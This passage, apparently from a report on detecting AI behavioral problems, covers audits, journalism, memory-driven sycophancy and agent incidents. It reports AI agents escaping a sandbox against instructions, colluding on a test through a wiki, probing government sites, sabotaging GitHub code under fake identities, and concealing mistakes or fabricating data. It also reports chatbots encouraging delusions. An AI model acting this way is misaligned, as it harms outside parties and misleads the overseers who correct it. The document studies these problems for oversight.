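All of these periods start when the developer learns of the incident or concludes that one has happened. Suppose people first encounter a problem on day 0, someone first records it on day 200, and the developer learns of it on day 260. A 15-day limit requires a report by day 275, and a 72-hour limit requires one by day 263. The shorter limit saves 12 days but leaves the discovery latency at 200 days. The report goes to an authority, and, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, neither the European nor the American rules require anyone to publish it.

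Most behavioral problems don't trigger SB 53's reporting deadline. The law defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers some security breaches and losses of control that injure people. The one behavior it lists that counts without an injury is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's antisemitic posts and the decline of Claude Code would not have qualified.

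The European definition is broader because it includes serious harm to a person's health and violations of fundamental rights. A user's mental breakdown could qualify if the developer had reason to think the model contributed to it. But Mengesha and colleagues note that the definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Small harms to millions of people do not count as one serious incident, and harm that builds up over months has no obvious date on which the developer learned of it.

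A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident also gives it a slight reason to look less hard for incidents. The EU code partly offsets this by requiring its signatories to monitor their models. The first employee to learn of an incident may be someone who sorts bounty reports or answers support messages. Those employees need to know which cases to pass to the legal team the same day, and the company should record both when each report arrived and when someone decided it was serious.

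## Using the findings of independent auditors and journalists

A bounty directs people toward the flaws a developer will pay for, but independent auditors and journalists choose their own targets, so they can investigate problems that a developer has not thought of or would rather not discuss. Because they cannot see production traffic, they have to get their evidence elsewhere.

### How an audit works

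An audit usually starts with a suspicion, for instance that a chatbot fails to direct teenagers in crisis to help. The auditor writes prompts or scripted conversations that should bring out the behavior, and sets up accounts like those of the people at risk. Before anyone reads the replies, the auditor must also decide what an acceptable one contains, because scorers could otherwise fit the standard to the replies. Testers then run the prompts, people or another model score the replies, and the auditor publishes the results.

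In October 2026, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, released an unusually detailed audit, *ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI had announced the teen version on August 18. It is a set of instructions, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that seem to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds, not a separate model, so the audit mainly tested a change to the harness.

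The auditors already had a baseline. They had run a full set of tests on ChatGPT between July 13 and August 17, and they repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts from August 25 to September 28. The two rounds came to more than 4,000 prompts. Of these, 390 different prompts concerned mental health, and three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. Replies to those 201 prompts, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, changed as follows:

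| The reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Common Sense Media stresses in its summary that after the launch ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made, but it had already missed 23 percent before. The drop from 77 to 74 percent is about six replies, which chance could easily produce. The ten-point fall in hotlines is less likely to be due to chance, which would produce a gap that large only about one time in 40.

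Results for single topics changed much more than the average. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63 to 3 percent on depression and from 88 to 77 percent on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4 to 58 percent on substance use. Such large changes in opposite directions suggest that ChatGPT had begun to treat particular topics differently.

It is less clear whether the teen mode caused the change, because OpenAI may also have updated the underlying model between July and September, as Common Sense Media acknowledges. If the testers had sent the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods, a similar change in those replies would have suggested that a model update was responsible. The nonprofit also did not calculate how often its scorers agreed with one another. That matters little for counting mentions of hotlines, but more for judging whether a reply sounded too much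 like a friend.

Anyone with a teen account could check some of the findings in a few minutes, without statistics. When a parent sets hours in which ChatGPT should tutor instead of giving answers, a teenager can delete a short prefix from the message and get the finished homework. In 80 runs with the tutoring mode off, ChatGPT showed a homework reminder 91 percent of the time but completed the assignment every time.

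The auditors found problems quickly. On August 26, eight days after the announcement, a tester who had described symptoms of psychosis told ChatGPT that the symptoms were a joke, and ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory. The public learned of this in October, at least 44 days after the announcement. A company that relied on published audits would have spent most of that time unaware of a problem the auditors had found.

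The start date of an audit of this kind needs care. OpenAI turned the features on gradually, so the testers first had to confirm that their accounts had the new mode. The alerts to parents about eating disorders were announced in August but did not start until September 10, so someone who tested them on September 1 would have recorded them as broken when they had not yet launched.

### An alert that never came

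The audit's most worrying result was that no parent got one of those alerts. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive a message when OpenAI's systems detect a high-risk conversation. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent, and played four invented teenagers who spoke openly of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

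Alerts did arrive on two other accounts, which the testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, one account produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, the other account produced two alerts, each within the hour. Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious any one message is.

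Before publishing, the nonprofit sent OpenAI a draft. OpenAI replied that a parent and child must have linked their accounts for about three hours before alerts can work, and later added this to its help pages. Only some of the test accounts had been linked that long. The nonprofit stood by its interpretation.

OpenAI's reply weakens the inference more than it weakens the warning to parents. Suppose six of the accounts were old enough to count. If alerts worked 39 percent of the time, six tests would have a 5 percent chance of producing none. The result therefore can't show that alerts never work on new accounts, but it does make it unlikely that they work most of the time. The accounts that produced alerts had both a long history of crisis conversations and a long-standing link to a parent, so the tests don't show which of the two mattered. Testing accounts that had been linked for a month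 but used only for homework would separate the two effects.

This is a good reason to send developers a draft. OpenAI knew something about its product that outside testers could have discovered only with a great many accounts, and the exchange made it public. Common Sense Media kept control of its findings and ratings.

### Ratings and counts

Auditors often condense their results into a rating, which spreads more widely than the numbers but is a poor measure of change. Common Sense Media considered ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers in August 2025, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. It raised the risk rating to "high" that October and to "unacceptable" in 2026. The nonprofit expanded its tests in between, and it warns that its 2025 and 2026 assessments do not directly measure how the product changed. A search team should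 ask for the prompts and counts and disregard the rating.

Outsiders can easily test competing products side by side. Common Sense Media (2025) audited ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. All four had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide, but they consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions that affect about 20 percent of young people. When four companies' products share a weakness, a fault in one company's harness is unlikely to explain it, and other chatbot makers have reason to check their own products.

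Like any rate measured on a tester's own prompts, the 26 percent of missed referrals does not show how many teenagers are affected. Public chat collections such as WildChat cannot show this either, because they do not record users' ages. In an earlier test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got dangerous advice from ChatGPT while posing as teenagers, but FOX 29 noted that nobody could say how many real teenagers had received such advice. OpenAI replied that some conversations start out harmless and become sensitive, and did not say when it would fix the faults.

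### When the tests themselves misbehave

Auditors can also find problems they were not measuring. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems on July 28, 2026. AISI then examined 122 test runs. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that 10 of those runs contained 19 cases in which an agent acted on its own in ways that involved real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

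The cases were found because someone was monitoring the network. A score for the attack task would not have revealed them, since an agent can solve its task and still do something alarming along the way. The 8 percent rate (10 of 122 runs) is for agents working on cyberattacks without their usual filters, whereas customers were using GPT-5.6 with the filters on. The 17 to two split can't be used to rank the models unless AISI ran each of them equally often.

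An outsider had noticed one of the cases without knowing that an AI agent was responsible. Carrier Management (2026) reports that in the last week of July, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, spotted an attempt to sabotage an open-source program on the code-sharing site GitHub. He posted a warning and stood by it when two other users argued in detail that he was wrong, and the attempt failed. Demir believed he had caught a human hacker until AISI contacted him. CIR Magazine reports that the agent had used fake identities. Demir's warning described the attempt promptly and accurately, but nobody could have filed it as a problem with a language model until AISI connected it with its own logs.

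### Tracing the requests to a Canadian archive

Investigators of an incident in Canada suspected AI agents but had no logs from whoever ran them. The search began after Reuters reported in early September 2026 that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. OpenAI had known about the wiki incident for weeks without disclosing it, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

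Within hours of the Reuters story, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was finding more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. A group he belongs to says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

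Transluce, a research lab in San Francisco, searched public records of web traffic, including those of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request and keeps dated copies. Agents had been using the archive to reach other sites, which left a record of their requests. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these records contained 899 requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada. The requests were made on May 28 and June 9 and were for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them probed the site for security weaknesses, apparently without success.

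Transluce reported the attempts to the Canadian government on September 28, 123 days after the first and 111 days after the second. The next day, Canada's cyber security agency said it was aware of possible suspicious activity by AI agents and had no indication that anyone had breached its systems, according to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026). Transluce published its findings on September 30.

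The first known report came 123 days after the first attempt, so discovery took at most 123 days. Transluce must have recognized the attempts somewhat before that report, and staff at the archive may have noticed strange traffic in June without telling anyone. Most of the delay came before anybody thought to look. The records had been public since the spring, and Transluce found the requests within a month of the Reuters story.

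Cable and colleagues wrote that they "do not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI". They suspect the company because the attempts resemble activity from the same months that they had already attributed to it. Both involved using Arquivo.pt, hunting aggressively for obscure facts, and probing for weaknesses. Agents from another company, trained on similar research tasks, might behave the same way.

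The evidence was much stronger for an attempt on a US Department of Education site on June 17. More than 10,000 requests to the site carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6 percent of those matched a single question from a public test of web research. Such a tag is easy to fake, but there is no obvious reason to fake it on 10,000 requests for school statistics. Transluce notified the department 100 days later, on September 25.

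Only the company that ran the agents could settle the Canadian question, by searching its logs for those requests. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press it was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing. Altman had said the company's wider review covered agents' use of the internet during training and evaluation, so if the agents were OpenAI's, they may have been running a model that customers could not yet use. Until someone establishes that, anyone keeping a list of problems should leave the model's name blank and record Transluce's suspicion beside it.

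### How journalists find problems

Journalists do some testing themselves. The best-known early case is from February 2023, when Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* published a long conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told him it loved him. Within days, Microsoft limited the length of chats. But reporters usually run only a few tests, mainly to confirm what a source has described. They contribute more when they obtain documents or persuade people to talk.

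In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. It permitted them to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

An auditor with a test account could have found that Meta's chatbot would flirt with a 13-year-old, but only the document could show that the company's own rules allowed it. This matters to anyone who relies on a developer's monitoring, because graders following those rules would have marked such replies as acceptable, even though users and their parents would have objected.

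Outsiders can sometimes read the instructions in a product's harness, and an odd prohibition there is a good clue to what the developer has been trying to suppress. Wired reported on an instruction that told OpenAI's coding model not to mention goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the wording, which also banned raccoons and pigeons unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI's staff already knew about the goblin habit, so Wired did not discover it.

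Insiders can supply dates that public traces don't contain, such as when employees first noticed something, but their accounts are harder to check. After the German wiki story, Reuters cited "four people familiar with the matter" in reporting that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the investigation. Willison explained that this phrase means anonymous sources whom the reporters and their editors find credible. He noted that OpenAI's denial was narrow, since the company said only that its legal team had not discouraged the investigation. He also thought a cover-up would make no sense when so much of the evidence was already on public websites. A search team can record an account like this as a claim, alongside the denial.

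### A mother's video

Other stories start with a person the model has affected. For *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, Dupré (2026) interviewed Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah who had posted a video of herself singing in the car with one of her daughters. When Robins looked at the post on Facebook, Meta's AI suggested the question "Who's the child passenger?" She tapped it, and the answer named both of her daughters, although none of her posts on the account had given their names. The AI had apparently assembled the answer from years of posts, many of them by relatives. It then suggested a question about the girls' ages and answered that too.

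Robins made a second video about this, and it spread widely. She had posted the original in the first days of September or just before, and by September 9 Meta said it had resolved the issue, according to Tech Times UK's *Are You F***ing Kidding Me?* (2026). No more than about ten days passed between recognition and the company's claim of a fix. The latency is unknown without the date when the feature began suggesting questions of this kind.

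The people most at risk here were not using the AI. A child whose name a chatbot gives to a stranger has no conversation to rate and no support ticket to file, and a stranger who wanted the name would be unlikely to complain about getting it. Ratings and complaints therefore could not have revealed the problem, except in the unlikely case that someone like Robins examined her own posts. To find it, a developer would have to grade replies for what they reveal about third parties, regardless of what the user thought of the answer.

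### What makes the news

Robins's story had a frightened mother, two small children and screenshots, and Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026), a public-radio episode, covered it again a month later. Two of Common Sense Media's findings drew less notice. After ChatGPT for Teens launched, replies to the mental health prompts became about half as long but harder to read, with the average rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention disorders, none of which needed one. Both faults could matter to a great many 13-year-olds, but neither is likely to lead anyone to contact a reporter.

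Coverage also leads to further reports, because readers learn from a story what to look for. The number of known agent incidents jumped in September 2026 partly because Reuters had prompted dozens of people to search for them, although the incidents had happened months earlier.

Press attention reliably brings disclosure forward. On September 18, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test of its abilities. Ortutay's timeline also includes a complaint from Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal that one of its agents had got into a government health statistics portal on June 18. Albanese announced the intrusion himself on September 24, 98 days later. In both cases the company's public account came months after the event, so an outsider who relied on the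 announcement would have dated the problem months too late.

### What outsiders are allowed to see

How much an auditor can learn depends on access, which the developer controls. Common Sense Media used ordinary accounts, all based in the San Francisco Bay Area, so it saw what a user there would see, including things no API test would have caught. For example, ChatGPT interrupted a conversation about hearing voices to ask which of two replies the tester preferred. But testers can't learn from an ordinary account why the model did something, and the nonprofit has asked for access before and after release, along with OpenAI's own safety results.

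A few investigators have had much more access. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two staff members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organization, work on its premises for a total of six days. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Readers need such a statement because a company that can edit a report can remove its main finding. Even so, studying one incident for six days at the company's invitation is different from being free to look for problems nobody has reported.

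Terms of service also limit auditors. OpenAI's terms forbid users from bypassing its safety measures, which auditors sometimes need to try, and a company can close an account in the middle of a study. Testers who pose as teenagers also have to give a false age. An auditor could ask permission first, but the company would then know which accounts to treat with special care. The most reliable results come from auditors who used accounts the developer could not identify and then shared their prompts so that the developer could repeat the test on its own systems.

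Developers can do more in the days before publication than most of the replies quoted here suggest. A draft from an auditor or a question from a reporter describes a specific behavior, often with a transcript. Staff can rerun the prompts on each current model, then search a sample of production traffic for the same behavior to work out when it started and how many people have encountered it. The press office often receives these messages first, so it should forward each one to the search team the same day. The company should record the day the message arrived as the date of the first report, unless an earlier report exists.

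## Finding problems that need memory or long use

Common Sense Media's testers got parental alerts only on accounts they had used for weeks. Some behavioral problems also appear only on accounts with a history, so a tester who sends one message from a new account will not see them. After months of use, the model's reply depends on much more text than the latest message, and the user may have changed too.

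### Stored memories

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. In products with memory, the software around the model saves notes about earlier chats and adds them to the text the model receives with a new message. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT uses both facts that people ask it to save and "insights" gathered from past chats. If the model once agreed that a user had discovered a law of physics, the notes may record the discovery as fact, and the next conversation then starts with it as background.

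Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a study chatbot for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 queries each. Five models then gave personal advice with and without each student's history, and another model judged whether the advice was too agreeable. Adding a memory profile of the student increased overly agreeable advice by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. An artificial conversation unrelated to the student raised Gemini's rate by only 9 percent, so most of its increase probably came from details about the person. The students used the researchers' own chatbot for only two weeks, so the study can't show how ChatGPT's memory affects replies after a year.

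Condensing a chat history into notes may make a model more sycophantic than giving it the whole history. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models on artificial conversations in which the user held a misconception. Models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that received the whole history. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts the notes, possibly because a note keeps the user's belief and drops the model's objection to it. *PersistBench* (2026) also identifies risks in notes about a user's identity and in notes about claimed expertise, which can lead a model to defer to a user who is wrong. OpenAI said in May 2025 that memory sometimes worsened GPT-4o's flattery, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

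### Long conversations

Even without memory, a single conversation can run to hundreds of messages. The model reads them all before each reply, up to a limit, and adapts to their tone and assumptions. The original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so it soon lost the beginning of a chat, while some current models can take in hundreds of thousands. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline at the first mention of suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules.

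*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. The chatbot went along with Lee, took the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. The researchers then gave each model the whole conversation, the first 50 turns or none of it, followed by a worrying message, such as one about a plan to stop psychiatric medication. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risk (for example, accepting the delusion) and for safety (for example, directing Lee to help).

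| GPT-4o's average score | No history | 50 turns | 116 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.77 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| Safety | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

A test using only first messages would have made GPT-4o look much safer than it was later in the conversation. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 for risk with no history, so a short test would have caught the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer as the history grew, perhaps because the longer history contained clearer signs of illness. The comparison covers 12 prompts, and each model wrote only one reply per prompt at each history length.

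Results from real conversation histories are less reassuring about newer models. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 histories from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. GPT-5.4 encouraged delusions in 16 percent of replies, compared with 50 percent for GPT-4o, but GPT-5.4's rate also rose with the length of the history.

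The rate in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o, was 86 percent, much higher than in GPT-4o's replay. Part of that gap arose because Moore and colleagues chose conversations that had bad replies. Some may come from the original product's memory and standing instructions, which the replay left out.

### Changes in the user

In late 2024 OpenAI and MIT recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Participants chose how much to use it, so unhappiness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse.

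The two could also reinforce each other. As a user grows more convinced, their messages show it, and the model adapts to a longer record of those messages. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that adjusting a chatbot's replies to signs of delusion in the user's current language substantially weakened this escalation, which suggests the replies were driving part of it.

Users' emotional dependence on a model may become obvious only when the company withdraws it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been out for 15 months, with GPT-5 without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman seemed surprised by how strong the attachment was, and OpenAI promised within days to bring the model back.

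### From the first complaints to the first estimate

The main events in the discovery of delusions among ChatGPT users were:

| Date | Event | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| September 5, 2024 | Saved memories reach free and paying users | |
| March 2025 | Altman and other leaders receive emails about revelatory conversations | Users |
| March 2025 | OpenAI and MIT publish their findings on heavy users | The developer's own research |
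| April 10, 2025 | Memory starts to draw on all past chats for Plus and Pro users | |
| May 4, 2025 | *Rolling Stone* reports on delusions | Journalists, using relatives' posts |
| June 3, 2025 | Free users start to get a lighter version of the new memory | |
| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | Users' families, through a court |
| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of psychosis or mania | The developer's own analysis |

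The *Rolling Stone* report, which appears to be the first in a major publication, grew out of a Reddit thread. According to Mind Matters, a 27-year-old teacher wrote in the thread that her partner believed ChatGPT gave him "the answers to the universe". Others replied with similar stories about people close to them.

The emails to Altman came before the April extension of memory, so the extension cannot have caused the first cases. The 24 days between the extension and the *Rolling Stone* report therefore understate how long discovery took. The emails came six to seven months after saved memories arrived. If the problem needed only long conversations, exposure began with GPT-4o's release in May 2024, about ten months before the emails.

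OpenAI took another seven months to publish an estimate. One idea from the MIT study was to remind people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea "fell by the wayside" for months, partly because some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07 percent of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Platformer calculated that this is 560,000 and 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. These figures include people who would have been ill without ChatGPT and some false alarms, which occur when measuring any rare condition.

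### Lawsuits

Complaints made through lawsuits usually reach the developer late because someone must first suffer serious harm, connect it with the chatbot and find a lawyer. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits.

Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis hotline, but also discouraged him from telling his family and finally gave him instructions for a method. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations, but this general statement does not establish that ChatGPT caused his death.

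Another case, a suit that Michael Lines filed on July 1, 2026, directly concerns memory. According to *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow*, an account of the complaint by the commentator Brinsa, Lines alleges that he told GPT-4o he had bipolar disorder and feared he was delusional, and that it encouraged his belief that he was Jesus. His lawyers say the product used its stored record of his diagnosis, medication and beliefs to keep him talking. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing, but it had not answered the specific allegations.

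The worst exchanges that Lines describes took place in March 2025, before both the April memory extension and the flattery update, so neither could have started them. Saved memories or one very long chat may have contributed, and an investigator would need the saved notes as well as the conversations to tell which. A search team can date the behavior from the transcripts and the report from the filing, which came about 15 months later. It can record the claimed cause as an allegation.

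### The 185 accounts

The largest collection of individual cases comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them. It collected accounts through a form on its website between August 7, 2025 and February 2, 2026. Clinicians and researchers at King's College London analyzed the accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, published in September 2026. After removing duplicates and unusable responses, they had 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from other people, mostly relatives and partners.

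ChatGPT featured in 126 of the accounts, Character.AI in 15, Gemini in eight, Claude in seven and Grok in five. The clinicians judged that 102 people had delusions, and in 50 of those cases the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. The most common theme, in 47 cases, was that the AI was conscious. Thirty-nine of the 185 people had gone into hospital, and four of the second-hand accounts described a suicide.

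Relatives reported that the person had lost insight, meaning they could no longer recognize their beliefs as a symptom, in 60 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent of users' own accounts. They reported isolation in 84 percent, compared with 31 percent. Relatives may have written mainly about the worst cases, but some users probably could not see what was happening to them. A reporting form that accepts only the account holder's complaints would miss those people.

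Among the 64 people whose accounts gave a length of use, the median was 12 months. This suggests that the problems develop slowly, though it does not show how long a person used the chatbot before the trouble began. Of the 86 accounts that dated the start of the harm, most put it between April and September 2025. That period includes the memory extension and the flattery update, but also the first wave of press coverage and the opening of the form, which would make recent cases more likely to reach the researchers.

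The accounts are most useful for learning what to look for, such as a chatbot that claims to be conscious. They cannot be used to estimate how common these problems are, because nobody knows what share of affected people found the form or how many users were at risk. Dividing the 126 ChatGPT cases by 800 million weekly users gives about 1 in 6 million, thousands of times lower than OpenAI's weekly figure for signs of psychosis or mania. The counts are also not evidence that ChatGPT is more dangerous than Claude, since ChatGPT has far more users. The clinicians could not verify any diagnosis.

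### How to search

The most direct method is to follow the same accounts over time. A developer could ask volunteers for permission, then grade a sample of each person's conversations in the first week and again after one, three, six and 12 months. A few hundred people are enough to show whether a model disagrees with its users less as the months pass, but detecting severe problems takes far more. If 0.07 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is OpenAI's figure, a group the size of the MIT study would include fewer than one such person that week, while a group of 30,000 would include about 21.

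A team can test whether memory causes a problem by asking the model the same question with no stored notes, with the user's own notes, and with a stranger's notes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses this design with artificial profiles. If a stranger's notes increase flattery as much as the user's own, the cause is probably the presence of a profile, not its content.

Graders also need to see whole conversation histories. A model might call a user's theory interesting in January, promising in March and historic in June, and each reply could look like a small step from the last. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a limited way to connect separate chats, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026. A model writes short notes on earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them for a limited time. In tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe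 responses across several conversations improved by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not reveal growing dependence or flattery.

Nobody has used a new model for months before its release, so a team has to simulate long use. The students in Jain and colleagues' study produced about 34,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in two weeks. At that pace, a year of use would produce about 900,000 tokens, which some current models can process at once. But a product with memory condenses that year into notes, so the team should run the simulated history through the product's own memory system. *DelusionEval* did not do this, and neither did Nicholls and colleagues, who used the API.

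Many simulations are also short. The scenarios in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) last 12 turns, but real delusions have often developed over hundreds or thousands of messages. Researchers can run longer conversations by having another model play the user, but Nicholls and colleagues doubt that a model can convincingly imitate a person in crisis. Real chat histories from consenting users are better material, though *DelusionEval* used histories from only 18 people.

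### The conflict with privacy

The methods above that use real histories all need to link one person's conversations, and many privacy protections deliberately remove that link. With Clio, for instance, an analyst can learn that many conversations in June involved claims of AI consciousness, but not whether the same people were asking for recipes in January.

A year of someone's chats can identify them through their job, illness and family even if every name has been replaced. Moore and colleagues used software to replace identifying details, and eight researchers then checked excerpts of up to 20 messages by hand. The team could not reliably anonymize longer histories, so it did not release them.

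One compromise is to have a program calculate how much the model's rate of disagreement has changed for each user and show analysts only the average for groups of at least several thousand. No employee would need to read the chats. The program would still hold a sensitive record of people's mental state, and the averages would not show why the rate changed. To learn why, analysts would need a smaller group of volunteers whose conversations they could read. People in crisis are probably less likely to volunteer, so that group would help explain the behavior but not estimate how common it is.

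### Whether long-term users were different to begin with

Even a perfect comparison of new and long-standing users could mislead, because the users who stay are not a random sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new users are lonely. If 80 percent of the lonely users stay for a year but only 20 percent of the others do, 80 of the remaining 260 will be lonely. The lonely share would rise from 10 to 31 percent even if the chatbot made no one lonelier.

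Comparing each person with their own first weeks of use removes this error, but not the effect of other events in their life. Sending the same question with and without a person's stored notes removes both, since only the notes differ, but it measures only the change in the model, not the change in the user.

Staggered releases can help show how memory affects users. Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* reported that the April 2025 extension initially left out countries including the UK. OpenAI could compare paying users there with those who got the extension. Suppose signs of delusion rose from 10 to 16 per 100,000 users with the new memory and from 9 to 11 without it. The extra rise of 4 would be an estimate of the effect of memory if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. But the flattery update came only two weeks later and may have affected people with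 the new memory more strongly, so the two effects would be hard to separate.

The strongest evidence would come from a randomized experiment. Giving people a feature suspected of causing delusions would be hard to justify, but a company can randomly assign a protective feature instead. It could turn on break reminders for a random half of long-standing users who don't yet have them, or offer a random half the option of starting each week without stored notes. If signs of dependence then fell in that half compared with the other, the difference could not be due to which users had chosen to stay.

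## Finding problems that appear only when the model acts as an agent

An agent can accumulate as much text in an afternoon as a chat user does in months, and its tools have effects outside the conversation. A coding agent may spend hours reading files, running programs, fetching web pages and making changes before it returns a result.

People are less likely to recognize a problem when a model acts as an agent, because they may see only a finished file and a short summary, whereas a chat user reads every reply. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes, make up missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source. Someone who received a spreadsheet with made-up data would see full columns and have no reason to complain.

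Agents can also do more damage. A wrong answer in a chat does nothing until the user acts on it, but an agent may already have deleted or published something. Sometimes the person harmed is the owner of a website the agent visited, who doesn't know an agent was there.

### Why short tests miss these problems

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step. The chance of at least one such action is about 1 in 20,000 in a five-step task and about 1 in 50 in a 2,000-step task. A developer who tested the agent on 10,000 five-step tasks would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no unwanted actions.

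Agents seem most likely to misbehave when they meet an obstacle. In July 2026 OpenAI ran its agents on a security test with 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed in forbidden messages to one another came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before. A test set with no impossible tasks would leave out this trigger, although agents often meet obstacles such as missing files and expired passwords in ordinary work.

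OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. An instruction to use only local files may have little influence 1,500 steps later, and running more 20-step tests would not reveal this.

### The long-running model of July 2026

OpenAI learned much of this from a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, reports that during limited, monitored internal use, the model behaved in ways that none of the existing tests had covered.

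In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat system. The model was working on a benchmark whose own instructions were to post results on the public site GitHub, and it followed those instead. To do so, it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at the same point, so they may have behaved well partly because they were less persistent. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and a series of later record-setting entries cited it.

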